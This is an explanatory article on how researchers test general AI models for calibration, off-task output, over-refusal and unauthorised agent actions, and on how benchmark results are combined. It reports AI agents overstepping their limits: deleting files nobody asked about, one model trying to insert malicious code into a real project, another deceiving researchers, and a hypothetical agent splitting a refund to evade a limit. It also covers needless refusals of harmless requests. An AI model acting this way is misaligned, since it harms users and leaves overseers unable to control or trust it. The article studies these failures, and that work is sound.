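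A model that abstains too often can score lower than one that answers more questions and makes more errors, even when errors are penalized. In Moon's experiment, at a threshold of 50%, the models told to reply with an answer or "I abstain" answered only 7% of questions and got 82% of those right. Applying an external threshold instead kept 46% of answers, of which 71% were right. This produced roughly ten times as many errors, but with the matching penalty of 1 point per error, it earned about 0.18 points per question, compared with 0.05 when the models were told they could abstain.

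The company can set its threshold from its own costs. Suppose it costs £2 to pass a question to staff and £10 to correct a wrong answer about delivery times. If p is the model's chance of being right, the model should answer when the expected cost of an error, £10 × (1 − p), is below £2, so p must be above 80%. If a false promise of a refund costs £40, the threshold for refund questions is 95%.

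## How do researchers test for overconfidence?

The company lets its model answer delivery questions only when its confidence is above 80%. Suppose the model reports 90% confidence in each of a batch of answers, but only 70% of them are right. At £10 per correction, errors cost an average of £3 per answer, so the company should have passed the questions to staff at £2 each. To detect such overconfidence, testers need the model's confidence in each answer and a record of which answers were right.

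### Measuring calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y is the correct one and P̂ is the model's confidence. For example, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence should be right.

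A finite test cannot check every value of p, so testers group answers with similar confidence into bins. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

Here n is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those answers that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 10 points.

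Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, which the ECE does not. Here average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 65%, so the model is overconfident on average. The ECE also does not show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy that reported 65% confidence for all 200 answers would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help the company decide which answers to send to staff.

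The *Brier score* takes both properties into account. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome,

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and reporting 50% every time gives 0.25. The model in the example scores 0.245, hardly better than that. Reporting 65% every time would score about 0.23, while reporting 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one would score zero.

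Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is about 80% confident in each of 200 answers, and researchers sort them into ten bins of 20. The accuracy in each bin will typically differ from 80% by about 7 points by chance, so the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages these gaps, will be about 7 points even though the true error is zero.

### Correcting a classifier with one number

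Neural networks were not always overconfident. Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study that found them typically well calibrated on two-class tasks. By 2017, networks were more accurate but often much less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the old LeNet design had an ECE of 4.85 points, while a 110-layer ResNet had one of 16.53. Most of the networks Guo and colleagues tested, on both pictures and text, had an ECE of 4 to 10 points.

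The overconfidence likely comes from training, because a network that already labels nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by giving those labels even higher probabilities. In one training run, the ResNet's error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities became less accurate. Larger networks and some newer training techniques were associated with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

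They largely corrected the problem with *temperature scaling*. A classifier computes a raw score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T, so that the confidence in the predicted label becomes

q = max_k [exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)].

Suppose the company's classifier gives its four labels scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0. Its confidence in the top label is 92%. Dividing the scores by T = 2 changes them to 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the confidence falls to 67%. Engineers choose the T that gives the correct labels in a validation set the highest overall probability. The labels stay in the same order when ranked by score, so accuracy does not change.

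This single number reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53 to 1.26 points. For a network that sorted news articles into 20 categories, a task closer to the company's, the ECE fell from 8.02 to 4.11. A correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49 because it fitted the quirks of the small validation set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction of its kind for classifiers.

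Temperature scaling works for the company's classifier because every message has the same four possible labels, and the engineers have labelled messages from the same source. A general model writing a reply has no fixed list of replies whose scores the engineers could rescale. It also handles many tasks, and a correction fitted to one may not suit another.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model trained to predict its own accuracy on one task can do so poorly on another. The researchers trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. After training on quiz questions, its predictions had a Brier score of 0.151 on new quiz questions, where lower is better. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25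 it would have got by reporting 50% every time. When the training also included LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming, the LAMBADA score fell to 0.108.

### What counts as confidence in a general model

Testers can measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to an answer, as they do with a classifier. This works best on multiple-choice questions, where one token, such as "B", stands for the whole answer. It works poorly when the same answer can be worded in many ways. For example, a model asked when a parcel will arrive might give "Friday" a probability of 30%, "On Friday" 25%, "It should come on Friday" 20% and "Monday" 25%. The model is 75% confident in Friday, but no single wording has a probability above 30%.

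Another method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, often with the help of another language model. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's confidence. Grouping by meaning solves the problem of different wordings, but the grouping can be wrong, and generating 50 answers takes far more computation than generating one. The method also misses errors that a model repeats every time, which are common in leading models.

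Kadavath and colleagues instead showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "true". Because the model judges a complete answer, the probability isn't split among different wordings of that answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. They improved when examples were added, and showing the model several of its other answers to the same question helped further on short-answer tasks.

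Testers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, even if the provider hides token probabilities, and the percentage can refer to an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording. But the model generates the percentage as text, so it need not match the model's token probabilities or how often its answers agree. The forum post *are language models good at making predictions* tested GPT-4's percentages on forecasting questions. Events that GPT-4 rated 80% likely happened only about 60% to 75% of the time, and those it rated 20% likely happened 35% to 40% of the time.

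The only expressions of confidence most customers see are words such as "probably" or "I think". These can show doubt about one claim in a long reply, which a single percentage for the whole reply cannot. But to calculate calibration, a tester must assign a number to "probably", and readers may interpret the word differently. A reply with no hedge is also hard to score, because it may reflect high confidence or just a direct style.

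### How training changes calibration

Early results on pretrained models were mixed. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that T5 and similar models were not well calibrated on question answering without further tuning. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration in Anthropic's larger pretrained models on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

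The models did well only when they saw all the options, each marked with a letter. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The good results therefore came partly from comparing the listed options, which is easier than judging whether any of them is right.

Post-training made calibration worse. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback were poorly calibrated, as expected, because such training concentrates probability on the answers that earn the most reward. Setting the temperature T to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests, so one temperature can sometimes work across several multiple-choice tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also found that the pretrained model was highly calibrated and that post-training significantly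 reduced its calibration.

Some post-trained models were still fairly well calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave answers an average probability of 96%, they were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

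Nakkiran and colleagues extended these comparisons to free-text answers and proposed an explanation for why pretraining should reduce overconfidence. Suppose a pretrained model gives its most common answer a probability of 70% on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could predict text better by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer. Pretraining rewards better prediction, so it should remove an error this easy to correct. The model can make the correction only if it can tell from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer.

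Part of this explanation is a proof that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its predictions. The explanation also assumes that pretraining finds these adjustments, and this assumption has only partial support. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on rewards, or when a model must reason through several steps to reach its answer.

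The results of more than 650 experiments on quiz questions and mathematics problems mostly matched these predictions. Pretrained models that answered immediately were nearly always well calibrated, regardless of their size or whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on example answers made calibration only slightly worse, but further training on people's preferences between answers made it much worse.

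*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) supports the view that the type of post-training matters. It tested models that handle both images and text and found that fine-tuning improved calibration more often than it worsened it. The LLaVA models in that study had learned from example answers, not rewards.

Less expectedly, step-by-step reasoning made models underconfident on school mathematics problems. Nakkiran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the share of its attempts that gave the most common answer. For example, 60% of the attempts might give 12 while the rest give various other numbers, so the model's confidence in 12 would be 60%. The most common answer was almost always right, although much less than 100% of the attempts gave it. On harder mathematics problems, pretrained models that reasoned step by step were still underconfident, but post-trained ones were overconfident.

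### Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

Tests of newer reasoning models often rely on stated confidence. For Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert-level questions, Scale Labs reports a root-mean-square calibration error based on each model's stated confidence. This measure squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. The earlier example, with gaps of 20 points and zero, has an ECE of 10 points but a root-mean-square error of about 14.

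The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results from Scale AI dated 1 May 2026. The last column of the table, calculated for comparison, shows the calibration error each model would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. This error equals the model's share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 points | 54 points |
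| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 points | 56 points |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 points | 59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 points | 64 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 points | 76 points |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 points | 96 points |

Calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but errors this large on questions that models mostly get wrong almost certainly mean overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, yet its confidence was only slightly more informative than claiming certainty every time. GPT-5.4 Pro was almost as accurate, and its calibration error was 18 points lower than constant certainty would have produced. Four leading models also scored below zero when wrong answers carried large penalties, which is another sign of overconfidence.

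These figures overstate how overconfident the models would be on ordinary questions. The organisers first removed questions that leading models of the time could answer, which left many that models confidently get wrong. Some reference answers may also be wrong, and a model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question looks overconfident. The organisers now update a version of the exam in response to feedback.

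Calibration error can also fall because models answer more questions correctly. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 80.2% on a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam. At that accuracy, even a model that always gave 100% confidence would have a calibration error of only about 20 points. Testers who want to know whether models have become better at assessing their own answers should therefore compare models with similar accuracy, or check whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

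### What people take from a confident answer

People who use a chatbot seldom see a confidence percentage, so they judge an answer partly by its wording. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims its reporters were checking. It identified 39 major errors in five months. Several models identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. ChatGPT misidentified a video of a fire in Glasgow as showing Tel Aviv, and gave a street, a date and the name of the Israeli outlet that had supposedly posted it. Such details can make a false answer look as if someone has checked it.

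Full Fact did not report how many answers it assessed, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. OpenAI objected that the charity had used OpenAI's developer interface rather than ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. These objections are reasonable if the results are used to measure current products, but the test still shows that models can present serious errors as fact.

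A more systematic test followed in October. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff graded the answers to 22 of the questions. The criteria included whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty and recognised that its information might be out of date. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A short caveat would have made some of these answers accurate. Researchers cannot calculate a calibration error from the results, because there is no confidence level for each answer, but they can identify missing caveats, which a test based on percentages would not detect.

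Surveys suggest that many regular users trust chatbots. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that 87% of UK respondents who had used chatbots for political information found them more accurate than inaccurate. Some of this trust may be deserved, since the paper also found that people learned about as much from chatbots as from searching the web.

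Trust also varies with how often people use AI and how often they encounter errors. According to YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, 43% of people who look up facts with AI every day rate their trust in chatbots at six or higher out of ten, compared with 14% of everyone who uses AI. Among people who use AI for facts, 21% of those who often encounter hallucinations give such a rating, compared with 35% of those who seldom or never do. Confident wording might keep trust high by making errors harder to notice, but the survey cannot show this. People who trust chatbots may also check them less and so find fewer errors.

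Better calibration could encourage people to rely on a model too much. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes a way to recalibrate post-trained models, warns that the method may increase trust in answers that can still be wrong. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence will be wrong.

The company can measure the effect of wording with a controlled experiment. It would write a confident and a hedged version of several right and wrong replies, and show every participant one version at random. It would then record how often people accept the reply without checking the returns policy. Because both versions state the same facts, a difference in acceptance would come from the wording. If the company hedges only the replies in which its model has low confidence, it can also test whether people accept fewer wrong replies without rejecting many right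 ones.

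## How do researchers test for off-task output?

The company's trained classifier cannot go off task because it can only output one of four labels (billing, delivery, returns or fraud), even if a customer sends a poem or a job application. Engineers therefore only have to count wrong labels.

A general model writes free text and may also take actions, so it can go off task in four ways. It can answer in the wrong form, such as writing "This customer sounds upset about a parcel" where the software requires "delivery". It can miss an instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. It can get the scope wrong by refusing a question it should answer or by helping a customer with chemistry homework. An agent can also take an action nobody authorised, such as closing a customer's account while issuing a refund.

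### Answers in the wrong form

Suppose the company runs a general model on 500 labelled messages. The model returns one of the four labels 460 times, and 437 of those are right. The other 40 outputs are sentences, apologies or labels the company doesn't use, such as "complaint". The model's accuracy is 95% (437/460) if the tester leaves out the invalid outputs and 87.4% (437/500) if the tester counts them as errors. A second model that returns 500 valid labels, 450 of them right, scores 90% either way, so the first model ranks higher only if the tester leaves out the invalid outputs.

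The better figure depends on what the company does with an invalid output. If its software passes the message to staff, the model has in effect abstained on 8% of messages and sorted the rest with 95% accuracy. If the software drops the message, the customer gets no answer, and 87.4% is fairer. If testers report both the 8% and the 95%, readers can calculate the 87.4% themselves.

Developers can prevent invalid outputs with *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks every token that would break the required format. Suppose a model must answer with one of four labels, and its first-token probabilities are 25% for "returns", 15% for the other three labels combined, and 60% for everything else, such as "The". The software sets that 60% to zero and scales up the rest, so "returns" rises to 25/40, or 62.5%.

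In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove that restricting a model to permitted tokens cannot lower its accuracy if the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, the format permits the right answer, and malformed answers count as wrong. Let P be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the right answer. At each step of that answer, the model gives the permitted tokens some total probability, and Z is the product of these totals. The constrained model writes the right answer with probability P/Z, which is at least P because Z cannot exceed 1. In one experiment, six Qwen models reasoned freely about a letter puzzle before another model extracted their answers. Constraining only the extraction raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

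Other experiments found large drops in accuracy. For *The Constraint Tax* (2026), Ray had a small Qwen model turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt merely described the format, every entry was valid and 91.5% were correct. With constrained decoding, every entry was still valid but only 48.0% were correct. In one case, the model booked a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept as valid. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that constrained decoding lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

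The conflict may arise because the proof treats the right answer as one exact series of tokens. A calendar program would accept the same entry with different spacing or field order. If the constraint permits only some of these versions, it may force the model into one it would rarely have written, which may make later tokens worse. Ray's experiment does not identify the cause.

Constrained decoding also hides some failures. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), the constraint raised the share of valid outputs from 79–93% to 100% for five small models, but errors of meaning remained. On the company's test, it would turn the 40 invalid outputs into labels. If half of these were right, accuracy would be 457/500, or 91.4%, but a job application might now go to the billing team with no sign of an error. The company could add a fifth label, "other", and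 run the test both with and without the constraint.

### Missed instructions

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built the benchmark IFEval from 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas or ending with a given phrase. Whether a reply follows these instructions is not a matter of opinion, unlike whether it is "friendly". Each of the benchmark's 541 prompts combines a task with one or more of these instructions.

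IFEval uses a program to check whether replies follow instructions, and it reports a strict and a loose score. The loose score allows for replies that may break a rule only because of an added line, such as "Sure, here it is:" at the start. The program also checks versions of the reply without its first line, last line or formatting marks, and accepts the reply if any version complies. This can wrongly pass a reply that is slightly too long. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions under strict scoring, but it followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts, or 79.3% under loose scoring.

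Newer models score close to the maximum on IFEval. LLM Stats, a website that collects published scores, listed the best open model at 95.0% in June 2026. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of instruction. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new types and 300 prompts based on real conversations with chatbots. One instruction asks for twice as many statements as questions, and another asks for every Nth word to be in French. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, while many models scored above 80% on IFEval.

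That gap does not prove overfitting, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult instructions. Their training experiments are better evidence. When they added more of IFEval's instruction types to a model's training, its IFEval score rose, but its IFBench score changed less.

Training on checkable instructions can also make replies worse. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded a small model for each instruction it followed. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general reply quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In an extreme example, a model answered a question about the price of flowers by repeating the required keywords. Adding a reward for general quality raised the AlpacaEval score to 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score to 30%. Testers who use such instructions therefore also need a person or a model judge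 to check that the reply does the task.

Scores on IFBench have since risen unevenly. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the benchmark, listed 82.9% for xAI's Grok 4.20, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of a broad index of ability. An undated leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%. With 300 prompts, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the order at the top is uncertain, but the Claude models are too far behind for chance to explain the gap. General ability evidently does not reliably predict how well a model follows unusual instructions. The company should test the instructions it will actually use, since a model that fails to put every fifth word in French may still keep to 50 words.

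Other successors change the kind of instruction. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), for example, uses instructions that conflict with habits a model learned in training. Most tests with programmatic checks still focus on English, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026).

Customers who write in another language expect a reply in that language, usually without asking for it. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 15 languages to test whether models do this. A model might answer an Arabic question entirely in English, switch to English for a line, or insert a stray English word. The Llama and Mistral chat models of the time had severe problems with this in many languages.

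*Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) gives the benchmark's two formulas. The line pass rate is the share of replies with every line in the right language. The word pass rate is the share of those passing replies that contain no stray English words. Suppose 10 of 100 Arabic replies contain an English line, and 9 of the other 90 contain a stray English word. Both rates are 90%, but only 81 replies are entirely in Arabic. A stray word may be harmless, such as a product name.

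### Refusing too much and answering too much

Post-training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and some models then also refuse harmless ones that sound similar. A customer who writes "These shoes are killing me, can I return them?" should get the returns policy, not a crisis line number. *XSTest* (2023) measures these needless refusals with 450 prompts. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that *XSTest* pairs safe prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill a process" on a computer, with unsafe prompts. The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

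The XSTest researchers read the replies and sorted them into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. A reply that offers only an alternative to the request counts as a full refusal. Any direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance, even if the answer is wrong, so the test does not measure helpfulness. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the method to 580 prompts, marks the words likely to trigger a refusal, and adds conversations in which the context makes a request safe.

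A product assistant must also refuse harmless requests outside its scope. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 21 assistants, including one for bank customers and one for medical appointments, each with written instructions listing what it may and may not do. In English, each assistant received 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 MMLU exam questions outside it. A language model also rewrote the exam questions to look as if they were within the assistant's scope.

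The combined score is the harmonic mean of two rates, 2AR/(A + R), where A is the share of proper questions the assistant accepts and R is the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised off-topic questions. The table shows results in English. For one row, the researchers added a line after each question telling the model to forget the text above and focus on its original instructions.

| Model | Accepts proper questions | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones | Combined score |
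|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 99% | 37% | 80 |
| The same, with the added line | 57% | 100% | 94% | 71 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 98% | 93% | 77 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 8% | 78% | 60 |

The added line made Flash-Lite refuse far more disguised questions, but also 43% of proper ones. The trade-off was smaller for the open model Llama 3.3 70B, where the same line raised refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and lowered acceptance of proper questions only from 99.6% to 98.3%. A model that better distinguishes the two kinds of question can improve on both measures, as the top two rows show.

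The combined score gives both errors equal weight, which rarely suits a real product. Suppose the company receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 are disguised off-topic requests. At Flash-Lite's rates, the added line would prevent about 113 off-topic answers but turn away about 3,930 more customers with on-topic questions. A shoe shop would not want an assistant this strict, though a bank worried about unlicensed financial advice might.

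Few customers disguise exam questions, so these refusal rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Real messages are more often borderline, such as a question about a rival's returns policy. The experiment shows that testing with single questions can make an assistant look more reliable than it is. Llama 3.3 70B, set up as an assistant for staff questions, refused 69% of disguised questions at the start of a conversation, but only 3% after it had answered one.

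### Actions nobody asked for

*SNARE* (2026) points out that tests of task completion count a run as a success even if the agent also makes an unrequested change. For example, an agent that issues the right refund but also deletes the customer's order history passes a test that checks only for the refund. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks but makes an unrequested change in 10 of those 80 runs, its completion rate is 80%, but only 70 runs are clean successes.

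Some agent tests now check for off-task actions. Artificial Analysis lists one for office software that scores the share of objectives an agent completes without violating a guardrail, and another that grades the final state of the databases. Comparing the whole database before and after a run reveals unwanted changes, but not whether an agent opened a file of customers' card details, because reading leaves the data unchanged. Testers need a log of everything the agent did to detect that.

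Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of evidence in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one of their 500 scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a live system's passwords. An agent that deletes everything tidies the folder but also destroys the passwords. They call an action overeager if the request did not authorise it and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive location.

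A program looks for overeager actions by comparing the files before and after each run and searching the logs of commands and tool calls. Before using each scenario, the researchers ran scripted agents on it to confirm that the task could be done without any overeager action and that a cautious script triggered fewer violations than a reckless one.

The researchers tested several models inside four coding agents, the products that give a model its tools and control when it must stop and ask the user. The table shows the share of runs with at least one overeager action for the three models they tested in all four agents.

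| Coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's off-task rate ranges from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product around it, while completion rates differ by only five points. The results therefore describe the model and the product together. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest off-task rates and completed the most tasks, although its rates leave out runs that timed out. The results probably overstate the problem slightly, since a person who rechecked 50 runs disagreed with about a quarter of the program's alarms. Those disagreements were all in one type of scenario.

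The wording of the prompt can hide overeager behaviour. In a pilot with 76 scenarios, GLM-4.6 in Claude Code took no overeager actions when the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. When the researchers removed that passage, the rate rose to 17.1%. In the full set, where other details also varied, the difference was 2.6 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Users seldom list everything an agent must leave alone, so tests should include prompts without such a list.

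### Incidents in 2026

Tests of agents can cause unauthorised actions. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, some safety filters were off, and some agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models and flagged 19. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

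On 23 October, AISI published an investigation of why the model did this. Anthropic also assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models. In one test, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. The model described real-world harm as a greater possibility but still took offensive actions. Testers therefore need to check what a model does as well as what it writes about the risks.

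These accounts do not show how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary work. The AISI agents were told to hack and had fewer safeguards than usual. In the incidents Anthropic assessed, the models kept to their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. But tests of scope are meant to detect this behaviour, in which an agent pursues its assigned goal by unauthorised means. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports AISI's warning that harm can arise when agents act "beyond their authorized scope".

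Off-task behaviour can now stop a release. OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety (Alyssa Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model had tried to deceive researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

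The company can test its refund agent on a copy of the order system with no connection to real payments, email or the internet. It should check each refund, compare the database before and after, and also block something the agent needs, such as permission to refund more than £100. A well-behaved agent would tell staff that it cannot finish the task. An agent that split a £150 refund into two payments of £75 to get around the limit would still pass a test that checks only the total.

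## How are results on many tasks combined into one comparison?

The company can rank two trained classifiers by their accuracy on the same 1,000 messages. Each has one score, so there is nothing to combine. Two metrics may rank them differently, for instance if the more accurate classifier misses more fraud, but the company knows roughly what each kind of error costs. Image researchers rarely had to combine results either, because network designs ranked in roughly the same order on ImageNet and on similar datasets.

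A general model gets a score on each task it is tested on, and different models lead on different tasks. Suppose the company wants one model for three jobs and tests four candidates, which get these accuracies.

| Task | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting messages | 96% | 92% | 80% | 78% |
| Answering policy questions | 94% | 90% | 75% | 72% |
| Issuing refunds | 88% | 91% | 90% | 89% |

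### Averages and win rates

GLUE and BIG-bench rank models by their average score. Here A averages 92.7% and B 91.0%, so A ranks higher. An average counts a point on every task equally, so one task can largely determine the ranking. For example, if models score from 20% to 90% on one task but only from 93% to 96% on two others, ranking them by average gives largely the same order as ranking them by the first task. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, add that an average rewards progress on tasks where points are easy to gain. Averaging also makes little sense when the tasks use different metrics, such as accuracy and response time.

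HELM instead ranks models by *win rate*, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tasks. With only A and B in the test, A wins two of the three tasks and leads by 67% to 33%. Adding C and D, which beat A at refunds but lose to B on every task, puts B ahead even though neither A nor B has changed. B wins all six of its comparisons with C and D and one of three with A, or 7 of 9 (78%). A beats each of its three rivals on two tasks, or 6 of 9 (67%).

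The new order has some merit, because adding C and D shows that A comes last on its weak task, while B comes second on both of its weak tasks. But A is only three points behind B at refunds, and the win rates would be the same if it were 30 points behind. The result also depends on which models are included, so B's developer could gain by submitting weak models that happen to do well on A's worst task.

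### A limit from voting theory

Zhang and Hardt treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, which lets them apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections around 1950. Consider any method that uses only each task's ranking of the models. It would ideally meet four conditions:

- It works for every possible set of rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
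- No single task decides the overall ranking alone.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

No method can meet all four. Win rates meet the second and third but fail the last, as the company's example shows.

An alternative is to rank one model above another if it wins on most tasks. Each comparison then depends only on the two models involved, but the results can form a cycle, which gives no ranking. In a nine-task example from Zhang and Hardt, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

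Real tasks may disagree in a more orderly way. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) illustrates this with HELM's results for MMLU, which have what voting theorists call a single-peaked structure. This means the models can be ordered so that, on every task, scores fall with distance from the best model on either side. With an odd number of tasks and no ties, majority comparisons between models then never form a cycle. The company's example has this structure with the models in the order A, B, C, D, and A beats each rival on two of the three tasks whether or not the other models are included. The guarantee applies only if the tasks a tester chooses happen to have this structure.

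### Variety against stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable real rankings are on 18 benchmarks. Their variety score ranges from 0, when all tasks rank the models identically, to about 1, when the rankings are unrelated. Arrow's theorem doesn't show how unstable real rankings are, and it doesn't cover averages.

For the seven benchmarks that use averages, the researchers considered the effect of replacing part of each task's answer key with random answers. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order. A program then searched for the mixture of replacements that changed the overall ranking most. On SuperGLUE, which has a variety score of 0.13, 12% of model pairs switched order. On Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six very different tasks and has a variety score of 0.82, 54% did. Benchmarks with more variety tended to have less stable rankings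 (the correlation between variety and instability was 0.96).

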